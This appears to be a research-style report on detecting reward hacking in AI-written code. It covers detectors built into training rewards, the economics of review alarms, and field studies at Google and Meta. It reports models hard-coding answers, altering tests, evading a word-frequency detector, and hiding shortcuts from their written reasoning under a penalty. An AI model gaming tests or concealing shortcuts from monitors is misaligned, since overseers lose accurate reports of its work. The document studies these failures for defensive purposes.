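Kezendirane compared simple rules with language models for detecting when an agent gamed its score. The task involved checking orders, not writing code, but the agent could cheat in similar ways, by removing unfinished orders from its list or marking orders complete without doing the work. A check with one rule for each trick caught all 14 cases of cheating and raised one false alarm in 35 honest failures. It was certain to catch every case because the study used the same definitions to label them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 of the 14 with one false alarm.

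The study then tested a trick that neither the rules nor the models' instructions mentioned. A scripted agent raised its completion rate by adding extra orders to the list and finishing those. The rules couldn't detect it, and Gemini flagged none of the first five cases or the 25 new ones. Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly but did not classify them as manipulation, even when the instructions defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress.

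## What happens when the detector becomes part of the reward

The detectors described so far scored code from models that got no reward for a low score. During reinforcement learning, a developer can make the score part of the reward, so that suspicious-looking code gets less reward. This may discourage shortcuts, but it may also teach the model to write shortcuts that the detector scores as honest.

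### The argument that training defeats detectors

Suppose two programs behave identically but get different scores from a detector. They pass and fail the same tests, so the one with the lower score always gets more reward, and training makes programs like it more common. Over many rounds, the scores can fall while the behaviour stays as bad as it was. This can happen even if the model has no information about the detector, because its attempts vary by chance and training reinforces the ones that happen to score low.

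A model can game general complexity metrics. Splitting the exam-score function in two lowered its complexity and nesting without changing any result, and splitting the incorrect version did the same. A complexity penalty could therefore produce simpler-looking code with the same faults.

A penalty on complexity or length could favour shortcuts. A lookup table has the lowest possible cyclomatic complexity, while an honest solution to a harder problem needs loops and conditions. In the HackTrace data, shortcuts were also usually shorter than honest work when the model could edit its tests, so a penalty on length would have given most of them an advantage.

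Some features are essential to a shortcut. A program that returns memorized answers has to get them from somewhere, usually literals in the code. If training removes the literals, it will often remove the shortcut too. Altered tests are an even clearer case, because a model can't change a test's expected answer without making the test file differ from the original.

| Feature | Could it disappear while the shortcut still works? |
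|---|---|
| Comments that name the shortcut | yes |
| Great length, deep nesting or high complexity | yes, and many shortcuts never have it |
| Expected outputs that appear as literals | sometimes |
| A changed answer in the test file | no |

This protection covers only the shortcut that the feature describes, and the model may switch to another. In the software-repair runs reported in *The Verification Horizon*, an agent passed 60.0% of the time overall, 47.3% when it tampered with the tests' expected results, and 72.3% when it retrieved a finished solution. These are only correlations, but a reward for passing would tend to reinforce retrieval. Retrieval may leave no trace in the final code, and even a perfect check for altered tests could miss it.

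### A penalty for suspicious code

Jiang and colleagues trained a model with the reward

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the program passes its visible tests and 0 if it doesn't, ψ (psi) is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty. In one set of runs with λ = 0.5, ψ averaged 0.88 for passes that used a shortcut, 0.02 for honest passes and 0.16 for failures. These scores came from a detector that reads the model's internal states, but the arithmetic is the same for a static one.

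| Attempt | Average ψ | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Cheating pass | 0.88 | 0.56 | −7.80 |
| Failure | 0.16 | −0.08 | −1.60 |

The last column is only an illustration, because the scores would change if the team trained with a different weight.

An honest pass earns the most at either weight. But the algorithm compares attempts at the same problem, and on a hard problem there may be no honest pass. Suppose two of eight attempts cheat and the other six fail. At λ = 0.5 the average reward is 0.08, so the cheating programs are above average and training encourages them. At λ = 10 the average is −3.15, and training discourages them. With these scores, cheating earns more than failing whenever

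1 − 0.88λ > −0.16λ

which holds for any λ below about 1.4.

The training results mostly fit this calculation. The table shows runs in which some training problems had a wrong answer in their visible tests, so no honest solution could pass. The team measured the results on other problems, whose tests were correct.

| λ | Shortcuts as a share of passes | Honest passes as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
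| 0 (no penalty) | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

An accurate detector does not by itself stop a model from cheating. When the team continued some of the runs at λ = 0.5, the detector separated shortcuts from honest passes with an AUC of 1.00, but 94.8% of passes were still shortcuts. The model kept cheating because shortcuts still earned enough reward after the penalty, not because it had evaded the detector.

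The calculation doesn't explain every result. Another detector penalized cheating passes less because it gave them a lower average score, 0.69, yet only 52.5% of passes were shortcuts at λ = 0.5. The team doesn't explain why.

### Training against static detectors

Some detectors read only the final files, and Jiang's team also put these into the reward, with λ = 10. They again used Qwen3-8B with read-only tests and the prompt that allowed memorized answers. In each training step, the model made eight attempts at one problem and could revise its program up to twice per attempt. GPT-5.4 judged whether the passing programs were honest. Without any penalty, more than 80% of passes were shortcuts.

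One detector, based on word frequencies, counts the words and word pairs in the files, gives more weight to distinctive ones, and combines the weighted counts by logistic regression. Before it became part of the reward, its within-problem AUC on read-only tests was 0.967, almost the same as that of the 22 static features. The table shows the results of training against each detector, with 95% intervals in brackets.

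| Detector in the reward | Shortcuts among passes, steps 20–120 | Shortcuts among passes, steps 140–240 | Honest passes per attempt, steps 140–240 | AUC, steps 121–240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 4.7% (2.9–6.8) | 19.8% (0.5–47.6) | 14.6% | 0.14 |
| 22 static features | 2.5% (1.5–3.5) | 1.2% (0.3–2.3) | 33.3% | 0.98 |
| 7 solution features | 10.5% (2.3–24.7) | 4.7% (0.5–12.3) | 32.4% | 0.99 |
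| Internal states | 1.5% (1.0–2.1) | 0.5% (0.1–0.9) | 24.5% | 0.89 |

The AUC column covers passing programs that the model wrote during training, and the other columns cover problems it hadn't trained on.

The word-frequency detector failed in the way the argument predicts. Its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14, so it ranked most shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work. Late in training, 344 of the passing programs in these runs (46%) were shortcuts, and the detector scored 339 of them below 0.5. Most shortcut programs in the data used to build the detector had a comment that named the shortcut, but most of the later ones had no comments. The evasion clearly happened, but how often it would happen again is uncertain, because most of the 344 shortcuts came from a few runs and the interval for the AUC is 0.08 to 0.78.

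Detectors outside the reward still recognized most of these programs. A detector using the seven solution features, such as the share of expected outputs that appear as literals, scored 89% of the 344 shortcuts above 0.5. One using all 22 features scored 78% of them above 0.5, and an internal-state detector flagged 96%. So a developer who keeps one detector out of the reward may notice when the model has learned to evade another.

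The detector that used all 22 static features remained effective for all 240 steps, while the one that used only the seven solution features let through 10.5% at first. Jiang and colleagues contrast the two, but both depended on the same seven features. The other 15 describe edits to the test file, which the model couldn't edit in these runs, so their values were the same for every program.

The two detectors gave those seven features different weights. The training data also contained altered tests, which the larger detector could identify from its test-edit features, so its weights for the solution features may have been better suited to hard-coded answers. The difference in performance may also be due to chance, since the intervals overlap in both periods. On the 344 shortcuts that evaded the word-frequency detector, the seven features did better than the full set, with an AUC of 0.96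 against 0.91. Because the tests could not be changed, the experiment doesn't evaluate the test-edit features, which should be the hardest to remove from a shortcut.

The training was also short. In 240 steps the model made 1,920 attempts, and even at three programs each, that is fewer than the 8,192 programs Amazon's model wrote in a single round. After 120 steps, the 4.7% rate of shortcuts alone suggested that the word-frequency penalty was still working, but its AUC had already dropped to 0.68 in the second half of that period. The static features could also fail in a longer run. The team trained only one model and didn't test targeted attacks on the detectors, so the penalty was the only pressure to evade them.

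### Penalties on honest code

A detector used in the reward also penalizes honest programs that look suspicious. Both static detectors scored 1,233 honest passing programs from the late word-frequency runs. The 22-feature detector scored 9% of them above 0.5, and the seven-feature detector scored 17% of them above 0.5. For honest programs in the original test data, the figures were 3% and 7%.

At λ = 10, a score of 0.5 subtracts 5 points from the reward, while passing adds only 1. The average scores of these honest programs, 0.14 and 0.34, would subtract 1.4 and 3.4 points, so an average honest pass would get a negative reward.

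The danger is that the model stops trying. This happened with another detector, which asks the model whether it responded truthfully and then reads its internal states. With λ = 10, it took an average of 1.99 points from honest passes in the second half of the first 120 steps. As training continued, the model returned an empty solution file more and more often:

| Training step | Honest passes per attempt | Empty solutions |
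|---|---|---|
| 120 | 18.5% | 41% |
| 240 | 7.2% | 74% |
| 360 | 2.2% | 90% |

At the end, the judge found no cheating passes. A developer who looked only at the rate of cheating would have called the training a success. A version of the detector trained on more complete labels avoided this collapse, and 26.2% of attempts between steps 260 and 360 were honest passes.

The static detectors didn't cause a collapse either, and honest passes stayed at about a third of attempts. The reason isn't clear. The high scores for honest code came from programs written under the word-frequency penalty, but honest programs written under the static penalties may have scored lower.

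An honest program can still be wrong. In the main runs with internal-state penalties and λ of at least 2, between 16% and 17% of attempts were honest and passed the hidden tests, while another 9% to 12% were honest and passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Roughly four in ten honest programs that passed the visible tests were wrong. Without a penalty, only 3% to 6% of attempts were honest and passed the hidden tests, so the penalty did produce more correct code. But a shortcut detector doesn't penalize honest mistakes, such as the plain sort that doesn't account for repeated values, so it gives no training signal to correct them.

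### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

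During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where Google excluded the reasoning from the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

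Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The number that the model didn't mention would then have risen from 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning would have recorded a modest improvement, even though the total had risen.

Google's case resembles the word-frequency result, though it doesn't involve static metrics. A model can stop mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning while still taking them in its code, just as removing a program's comments doesn't change how it works. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

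### Rewards for code quality

Other researchers have put static measurements into the reward to get cleaner code. Kadam, reviewing earlier studies, found that training on a single automatic quality score invites gaming. When the reward measured only quality, models learned to write empty programs or only comments. Penalties from static analysis alone also pushed small models toward shorter answers.

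To see why this happens, suppose a program earns 1 for passing its visible tests and loses 0.1 for each unit of cyclomatic complexity. The table lists the rewards of three of the programs for finding the second-largest value, a failed attempt with a complexity of 5, and a function that does nothing.

| Program | Passes visible tests | Complexity | Reward | Reward if the penalty applies only to passes |
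|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution using `set()` | yes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lookup table | yes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neighbour check | yes | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Failed attempt | no | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Empty function | no | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |

When the model can't yet solve a problem, the empty function gets a higher reward than a serious attempt. Applying the penalty only to programs that pass removes this advantage. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends a similar design, in which the main reward comes from running the code and secondary preferences count only if the code is correct. Neither design stops the lookup table, which passes the visible tests and gets the same reward as the correct solution.

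A static score can also be a useful reward. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained DiffuCoder, a model that refines a whole program over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. They compared a reward based on test results with several that don't run the code, including the score from Pylint, which combines warnings about likely errors, style and complexity. The table shows the share of problems that the model solved in all three attempts.

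| Only reward in training | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 53.9% | 60.8% | 14.9% |
| Pylint score | 67.1% | 61.7% | 15.5% |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 65.7% | 60.2% | 13.8% |
| Whether the answer contains extractable code | 65.2% | 57.7% | 14.0% |
| Whether the code parses | 52.0% | 58.3% | 7.3% |

The model trained on Pylint scores evidently didn't just write empty programs, since it solved more problems than the one trained on test results. But most of its gain on HumanEval may have little to do with code quality, because a reward that only checked whether the answer contained code did nearly as well there. Ouyang and colleagues point out that when almost every attempt fails its tests, the test reward is nearly always zero and the model learns little from it. Pylint also checks for real faults, such as undefined names, so these results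 don't show that rewarding low complexity makes code more correct. On a second model, the benefits were smaller and varied by benchmark.

Optimizing a static score can do harm even without reinforcement learning. Kadam tested a method that shows a model the static-analysis warnings for its code and asks for a revision. Compared with generating several programs and keeping the best-ranked one, revision reliably improved only the warning counts, and a judge rated the revised code lower for every model. Revision also lowered the pass rate on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, by up to 9.94 percentage points. When programs were ranked instead, two Gemma models passed fewer hidden tests as the ranker got more programs to choose from. Neither method detectably changed correctness on newer contest problems, so the losses may be specific to HumanEval+, where the strongest models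 have little room to improve.

No published experiment seems to have trained a model against a detector based purely on complexity. The closest are the rewards based on Pylint and the seven solution features, which include program length and the number of branches but also depend on literals. If the evasion argument is right, training against a complexity detector would lower complexity scores with little effect on the share of wrong programs. Researchers could test this in Jiang's training setup by replacing ψ with a complexity score and measuring how many passing programs fail the hidden tests before and after.

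### Changing the detector during training

*The Verification Horizon*, a paper from the Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves. The paper says a check guides the model well until the model gets good enough to exploit the check's gaps. Developers then have to improve the check, and the cycle repeats. The team also found that judges that only read the source code of web pages tended to favour longer code, and it got better results with a judge that opened each page in a browser and used it.

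For software repairs, the team combined a filter for badly specified tasks with a monitor that tracks the agent's actions, including the commands it runs. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team reports only the combined effect of the filter and the monitor, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from the monitor.

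Applying this approach to static features would mean labelling new programs during training and adding a feature whenever a new shortcut appeared. Someone would first have to find the shortcut another way, because the existing features would give it a low score.

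## What an alarm is worth to a reviewer

Outside training, a detector's main use is to decide which programs a person reads. Its value then depends on how often its alarms are right, how long the flagged code takes to review, and whether another check would have found the same faults.

### How many alarms are right

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The check correctly flags a share rb of all programs and wrongly flags a share f(1 − b), so

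share of alarms that are right = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The table applies this to the famous NASA result for general metrics and to the 22 features for detecting shortcuts.

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Alarms right at a 10% base rate | Alarms right at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General metrics | 71% | 25% | 24% | 2.8% |
| Shortcut features | 74.6% | 1% | 89% | 43% |

The two detectors have almost the same recall but differ in their false-alarm rates. When faults are rare, nearly every program is fault-free, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many wrong flags. An alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by r/f, the recall divided by the false-alarm rate, which is about 3 for the general metrics and 75 for the shortcut features.

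The base rates in the two rows refer to different things, because the second detector looks only for shortcuts. If 100 of 1,000 programs are wrong but only 20 of those are shortcuts, the second detector finds about 15 of the 20 and almost none of the 80 honest mistakes.

An alarm also helps only if the reviewer then finds the fault. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the reward-trained model and approved 47.9% of the wrong ones. If 10% of 1,000 programs were wrong, such reviewers would take 155 hours to read them all and would find 52 faults, or one every three hours. If they read only the 296 programs that the general metrics flag, they would take 46 hours and find 37 faults, or one about every 1.2 hours. If only 1% of the programs were wrong, they would spend 30 hours per fault found without the alarm and 11 with it.

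By this estimate, even a mediocre alarm more than halves the time a reviewer needs to find a fault. But the estimate assumes that flagged programs take no longer to read than others, which is unlikely if the alarm is based on length or complexity.

### Measured base rates

Rajan's audit gives one of the few measured base rates for code that a training process had rewarded. It uses SWE-smith, a set of repair tasks. The makers of SWE-smith released 5,016 agent runs they had used to train another model. They had kept only runs whose patches passed the tests.

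Rajan extracted 3,973 patches and excluded the 280 that matched the reference fix. The audit covered one of the remaining patches per task in 12 software projects. For each patch, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a short script that called the changed code on several inputs and marked which inputs the task description covered. Rajan ran each script on the reference fix and on the patch, and got a usable result for 873 patches. Of these, 530 behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 169 (19.4% of the 873) did so on an input that the description covered.

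That 19.4% is an upper bound on the wrong fixes that the scripts exposed. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 differences and classified 60 as wrong fixes, 91 as harmless (such as a different order of results) and 18 as unclear. Those 60 give the lower figure of 6.9%. A second model classified 56 of the 60 and another 32 as wrong, so the rate is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of these cases, and the 12 projects weren't a random sample.

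The next table compares this audit with others. The last column shows how often an alarm would be right if the NASA recall and false-alarm rate carried over.

| Passing code examined | What counts as faulty | Base rate | Alarms right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs, Yao and colleagues | fails a new test of a stated or implied requirement | 34.4% | 60% |
| SWE-smith, Rajan | differs from the reference on a described case | 19.4% | 41% |
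| SWE-smith, Rajan | judged a wrong fix | 6.9% | 17% |
| R2E-Gym training runs, Rajan | judged a wrong fix | 5.4% | 14% |
| Open-SWE-Traces training runs, Rajan | judged a wrong fix | 2.3% | 6% |
| DeepSWE leaderboard, Rajan | judged a wrong fix | 0.9% | 2.5% |

The same alarm could therefore be right most of the time or almost never, depending on the code and on what its owner counts as a fault. A developer can better estimate the share of faulty programs by carefully checking a random sample. If 20 of 200 programs are faulty, the true rate is probably between 7% and 15%.

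Severe faults are much rarer. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, studied code changes at Meta, where 305 of 181,052 changes (0.17%) caused a serious incident. Meta's logistic regression scored each change using about a dozen features. A few came from the code, such as the complexity of the edited files, but most described the change, its author or the files' history. Holding back the 5% of changes it scored as riskiest, about 9,050 changes, would have caught 57 of the incidents (18.7%), or about one incident for every 159 changes held back.

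Such an alarm can still be worth having if acting on it is cheap. It pays to act when

share of alarms that are right × cost of a missed fault > cost of acting on an alarm

If one in 159 held-back changes would have caused an incident, holding them back is worthwhile only if an incident is at least 159 times as bad as holding back one change. That is plausible if the change only has to wait until Monday, but much less so if an engineer has to spend a day reviewing it.

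### Counting lines instead of files

Recall and false-alarm rates count every file equally, but some files take a reviewer much longer than others. Effort-aware evaluation measures how many faults a reviewer finds for a given amount of reading, usually counted in lines of code.

In this invented project of 100 files, there is one fault per 2,000 lines in both long and short files.

| | Long files | Short files |
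|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 20 | 80 |
| Lines per file | 1,000 | 100 |
| Faulty files | 10 | 4 |

An alarm that flags every long file has a recall of 10 out of 14, or 71%, and a false-alarm rate of 10 out of 86, or 12%. By these measures it beats the NASA predictor. But the long files contain 20,000 of the project's 28,000 lines, so the reviewer reads 71% of the code to find 71% of the faults, which is no better per line than opening files at random. The Firefox predictors based on complexity had nearly the same problem, since the files they flagged contained at least 74% of the code.

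A common effort-aware measure is recall at 20% of effort, the share of faulty files that a reviewer finds by reading the top of the ranking until they have covered a fifth of all lines. The 20% is only a convention, as *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) points out. Another measure, P_opt, avoids choosing a cutoff. It plots the share of faults found against the share of lines read and compares the area under this curve with the areas for the best and worst possible orders:

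P_opt = 1 − (area of best order − area of ranking) / (area of best order − area of worst order)

A perfect ranking scores 1, the worst ranking scores 0, and a random one averages 0.5. In the example, reading the long files first scores 0.5.

Counting only lines can mislead too, because opening a file and working out its purpose also takes time. *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (2019) gives the example of a project with 2,000 modules, 40 of them faulty, where a ranking finds 10 of the faulty modules within the 20% limit but makes the reviewer open 600 modules. A ranking that puts short files first can look efficient per line but make the reviewer switch constantly between unrelated pieces of code.

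A flag on a whole file also leaves the reviewer to find the fault. In the software releases studied in *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020), 97% to 99% of the lines in a faulty file typically had no defect. Flagging single functions leaves less code to search, and most metrics can be computed for a function as easily as for a file.

### Field studies at Google and Meta

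Google tried giving such warnings to its own programmers. Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, first showed volunteers the results of existing prediction algorithms. According to a review of the study by Peters (2013), one algorithm kept a running list of files likely to contain bugs, with one version favouring newer files and another favouring older ones. The other ranked files by how many bugs developers had fixed in them.

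The team concluded from conversations with the developers that a useful warning must suggest something to do, make its reason obvious and favour files that are causing trouble now. They adapted the simple ranking to give recent fixes more weight, which met the last two requirements, and deployed it across the company. They found no identifiable change in developers' behaviour after the deployment.

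Google later switched the system off. Boyter (2015), in *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm*, quotes an explanation from the person who wrote Google's original announcement. Developers could do little with a warning that a file was risky, and a file stayed on the list even after they had fixed it. The warnings also could have distracted developers from more useful ones from tools such as FindBugs, which searches for specific programming errors. Some teams did use the reports to choose which code to reorganize.

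The system used bug history, so its failure isn't evidence about the accuracy of static metrics. But an alarm based on metrics could frustrate developers in the same way. Correcting `>` to `>=` in the exam-score function leaves all nine metrics unchanged, so a function flagged before the fix would still be flagged after it. A flag for deep nesting at least identifies the lines to read, but a flag for a changed test is more useful because the reviewer can see the edit and undo it.

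Meta had more success when it attached a specific action to the warning. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week trial that randomly assigned 15,794 code changes from the riskiest 5% to either the usual process or a new one. The new process added a recommended reviewer and warned anyone who tried to submit a risky change without that person's approval or another accepted safeguard. They could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

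Reviewers made 6.2% more comments under the new process, and authors abandoned 13.1% more changes. The share of changes whose final version fell below the risk threshold rose by 9.6%, while the time from first draft to completion rose by only 0.45%. This shows that a risk score can affect behaviour when the system also gives people an action to take.

The trial doesn't show how many faults the process prevented, because it did not report incidents. The fall in risk scores is weak evidence of safer code, since authors could see that a lower score would remove the warning. Every change in the trial was risky, so the results also can't show whether adding a reviewer to randomly chosen changes would have had the same effect. The scores came from a fine-tuned language model, not from static metrics.

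### Other ways to check the same code

Hidden tests are the most direct alternative because they check what a program does, but correct ones are hard to write. Rajan asked a language model to write tests that would expose known wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. A developer who has a reference fix can discard these bad tests. Without a reference fix, a developer could easily reject correct programs because of them.

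Yao and colleagues reduced the cost of their audit by reusing tests. This version examines a random sample of programs in depth. When a test exposes a fault in one of them, the audit runs that test on every other program for the same task. On three benchmarks, this found 72.4% as many faulty programs as the full audit at 15.4% of the cost.

A developer without a reference can instead ask a model for several solutions and compare what they do. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define incoherence as the chance that two independently generated programs give different outputs on a random input. If each input has only one right output, at least one of two programs that disagree must be wrong. With E as the chance that a single program gives a wrong output, this means

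incoherence ≤ 2E

If two solutions disagree on 20% of inputs, the model's programs must be wrong on at least 10% of inputs on average. Disagreement shows that the model makes errors on the task, but not which program is wrong. The guarantee fails for tasks that allow several right answers.

The team tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task and 1,000 automatically generated inputs. Disagreement among the programs revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. The next table shows how GPT-4o's results changed with the number of programs. The cost per task is the team's total bill divided by the number of tasks.

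| Programs per task | MBPP: tasks with errors detected | MBPP: cost per task | HumanEval: tasks with errors detected | HumanEval: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.4 cents | 33% | 0.5 cents |
| 10 | 72% | 2.1 cents | 70% | 2.7 cents |
| 50 | 81% | 10.3 cents | 82% | 13.5 cents |

The method misses errors that all the solutions share. In the earlier example, the plain sort and the neighbour check disagree on [7, 7, 4], which reveals an error, but on [7, 4, 7] both wrongly return 7. The two benchmarks also consist of short functions, for which generating inputs is easy. In a large software project, comparing two versions of a change may require a database or a running server.

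Linters such as Pylint search code, without running it, for known patterns like a variable used before it has a value. Their warnings identify a line and a problem, which is the quality Google's developers wanted. But linters have no information about the task, so they can't detect that the plain sort ignores repeated values.

A language model can read both the task and the code, but its judgment needs checking. In Rajan's repair experiments, a model judge claimed that a test would block a wrong patch in 61 cases that could be checked by running the code, and it was right in only 31 of them. Fine-tuning can help a lot. At Meta, Abreu and colleagues compared language models with the logistic regression, with each holding back 5% of changes. Their best language model caught 12.1% of incidents before they fine-tuned it on past changes and 26.2% afterwards, compared with 18.7% for the regression.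 These were older models with at most 34 billion parameters, so current ones may do better.

| Check | What it needs | What it can find | What it misses | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General metrics | the program | unusually long or tangled code | faults in ordinary-looking code | about a millisecond |
| Shortcut features | the program and its tests | hard-coded answers and altered tests | other shortcuts and honest mistakes | about a millisecond |
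| Linter | the program | known error patterns | misunderstandings of the task | little computing time |
| Several solutions | more programs, inputs and a sandbox | errors that the solutions don't share | errors common to all of them | 2–3 cents per short task for ten |
| Hidden tests | correct expected outputs and a sandbox | failures on the tested inputs | failures on other inputs | mostly the cost of writing them |
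| Language model | the task, the program and ideally the tests | in principle, any visible fault | faults with a plausible excuse | 36 milliseconds for a small model |

### What metrics add to the other checks

If other checks run first, fewer faults remain for the metrics to find. If 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty, and an earlier check removes 67 of the faulty ones and no sound ones, 33 of the remaining 933 are faulty, a base rate of 3.5%. An alarm with the NASA rates would then be right 9% of the time, down from 24%. Its recall could also fall if the remaining faults are mostly in ordinary-looking code.

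Metrics may add especially little when a reviewer compares several solutions. If ten solutions all contain the same misunderstanding, they probably have similar structure and length too, so a metric would have little basis for singling out any of them.

Jiang and colleagues most clearly measured what static features add to other detectors. They combined their 22 static features with detectors that read the model's internal states, and the within-problem AUC rose from 0.987 for the best single internal detector to 0.997 for the combination. The features helped because they were better at detecting altered tests, while the internal detector was better at detecting hard-coded answers. But a detector that read the model's internal states as the model processed the finished files again scored 0.998 without any static features. The advantage of adding static features was therefore mainly speed,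 since the combination took about 8 milliseconds and the second pass 32.

That result concerns features designed to detect known shortcuts. No published study seems to have measured what general metrics add for model-written code that has already passed tests, a linter and a model's review. Abreu and colleagues describe combining their language model's score with the regression, which includes file complexity, but don't report how many more incidents the combination caught. A direct test would compare how many faults reviewers find in the same number of hours with and without the metrics.

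### Ordering the review queue

A reviewer with four free hours and too much code to read can still use metrics to decide what to read first, even if most of the programs near the top of the list are sound. To find the most faults per line read, the reviewer should rank programs by their estimated chance of a fault divided by their length. The table does this with the estimates from the earlier Naive Bayes example, assuming 500 lines for a long module and 100 for a short one.

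| Module | Chance of a fault | Lines | Expected faulty modules per 1,000 lines read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and deeply nested | 10% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Long and deeply nested | 40% | 500 | 0.8 |
| Short, not deeply nested | 4% | 100 | 0.4 |
| Long, not deeply nested | 18% | 500 | 0.36 |

The module most likely to be faulty ranks second because it takes five times as long to read as the module ranked first. A reviewer who cares more about serious faults could multiply each module's chance of being faulty by the harm a fault would cause, so that code that handles payments ranks above code that formats reports.

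The reviewer should spend part of their time on programs chosen at random. Otherwise nobody will learn how many faults the ranking puts at the bottom, or notice when the ranking stops working.

### Watching a model's averages

A metric that says little about one program can still reveal a change across thousands. During training, a developer could give every checkpoint the same set of problems and compare the average length, nesting or number of warnings. Using the same problems prevents a harder batch from looking like a change in the model. If d is the average change per problem, s the standard deviation of those changes and k the number of problems, then

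z = d / (s / √k)

measures how large the change is compared with chance variation. With 200 problems, an average increase of 3 lines and a standard deviation of 12, z is 3.5, which chance would rarely produce. Yet three extra lines in a single program would mean nothing.

Averages of general metrics can fail to reveal a rise in shortcuts. If shortcuts are 20 lines shorter than honest programs and rise from 1% to 5% of the total, the average length falls by only 0.8 lines, which is about the size of chance variation in this example. Counting the programs that the shortcut features flag is more sensitive. These features have a recall of 74.6% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the number of flags among 1,600 programs would rise from about 28 to 75.

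The developer can also estimate the share of shortcuts from the share of programs flagged, q:

estimated base rate = (q − f) / (r − f)

For 75 flags in 1,600 programs, this gives an estimate of 5%, even though the flags don't reliably identify every shortcut. It depends on recall and false alarms staying the same, and training can change both. When the word-frequency detector was part of the reward, the model's later shortcuts mostly scored as honest, so counting flags would have missed most of them. A sudden fall in flags is therefore as good a reason as a sudden rise to read a random sample of the new programs.
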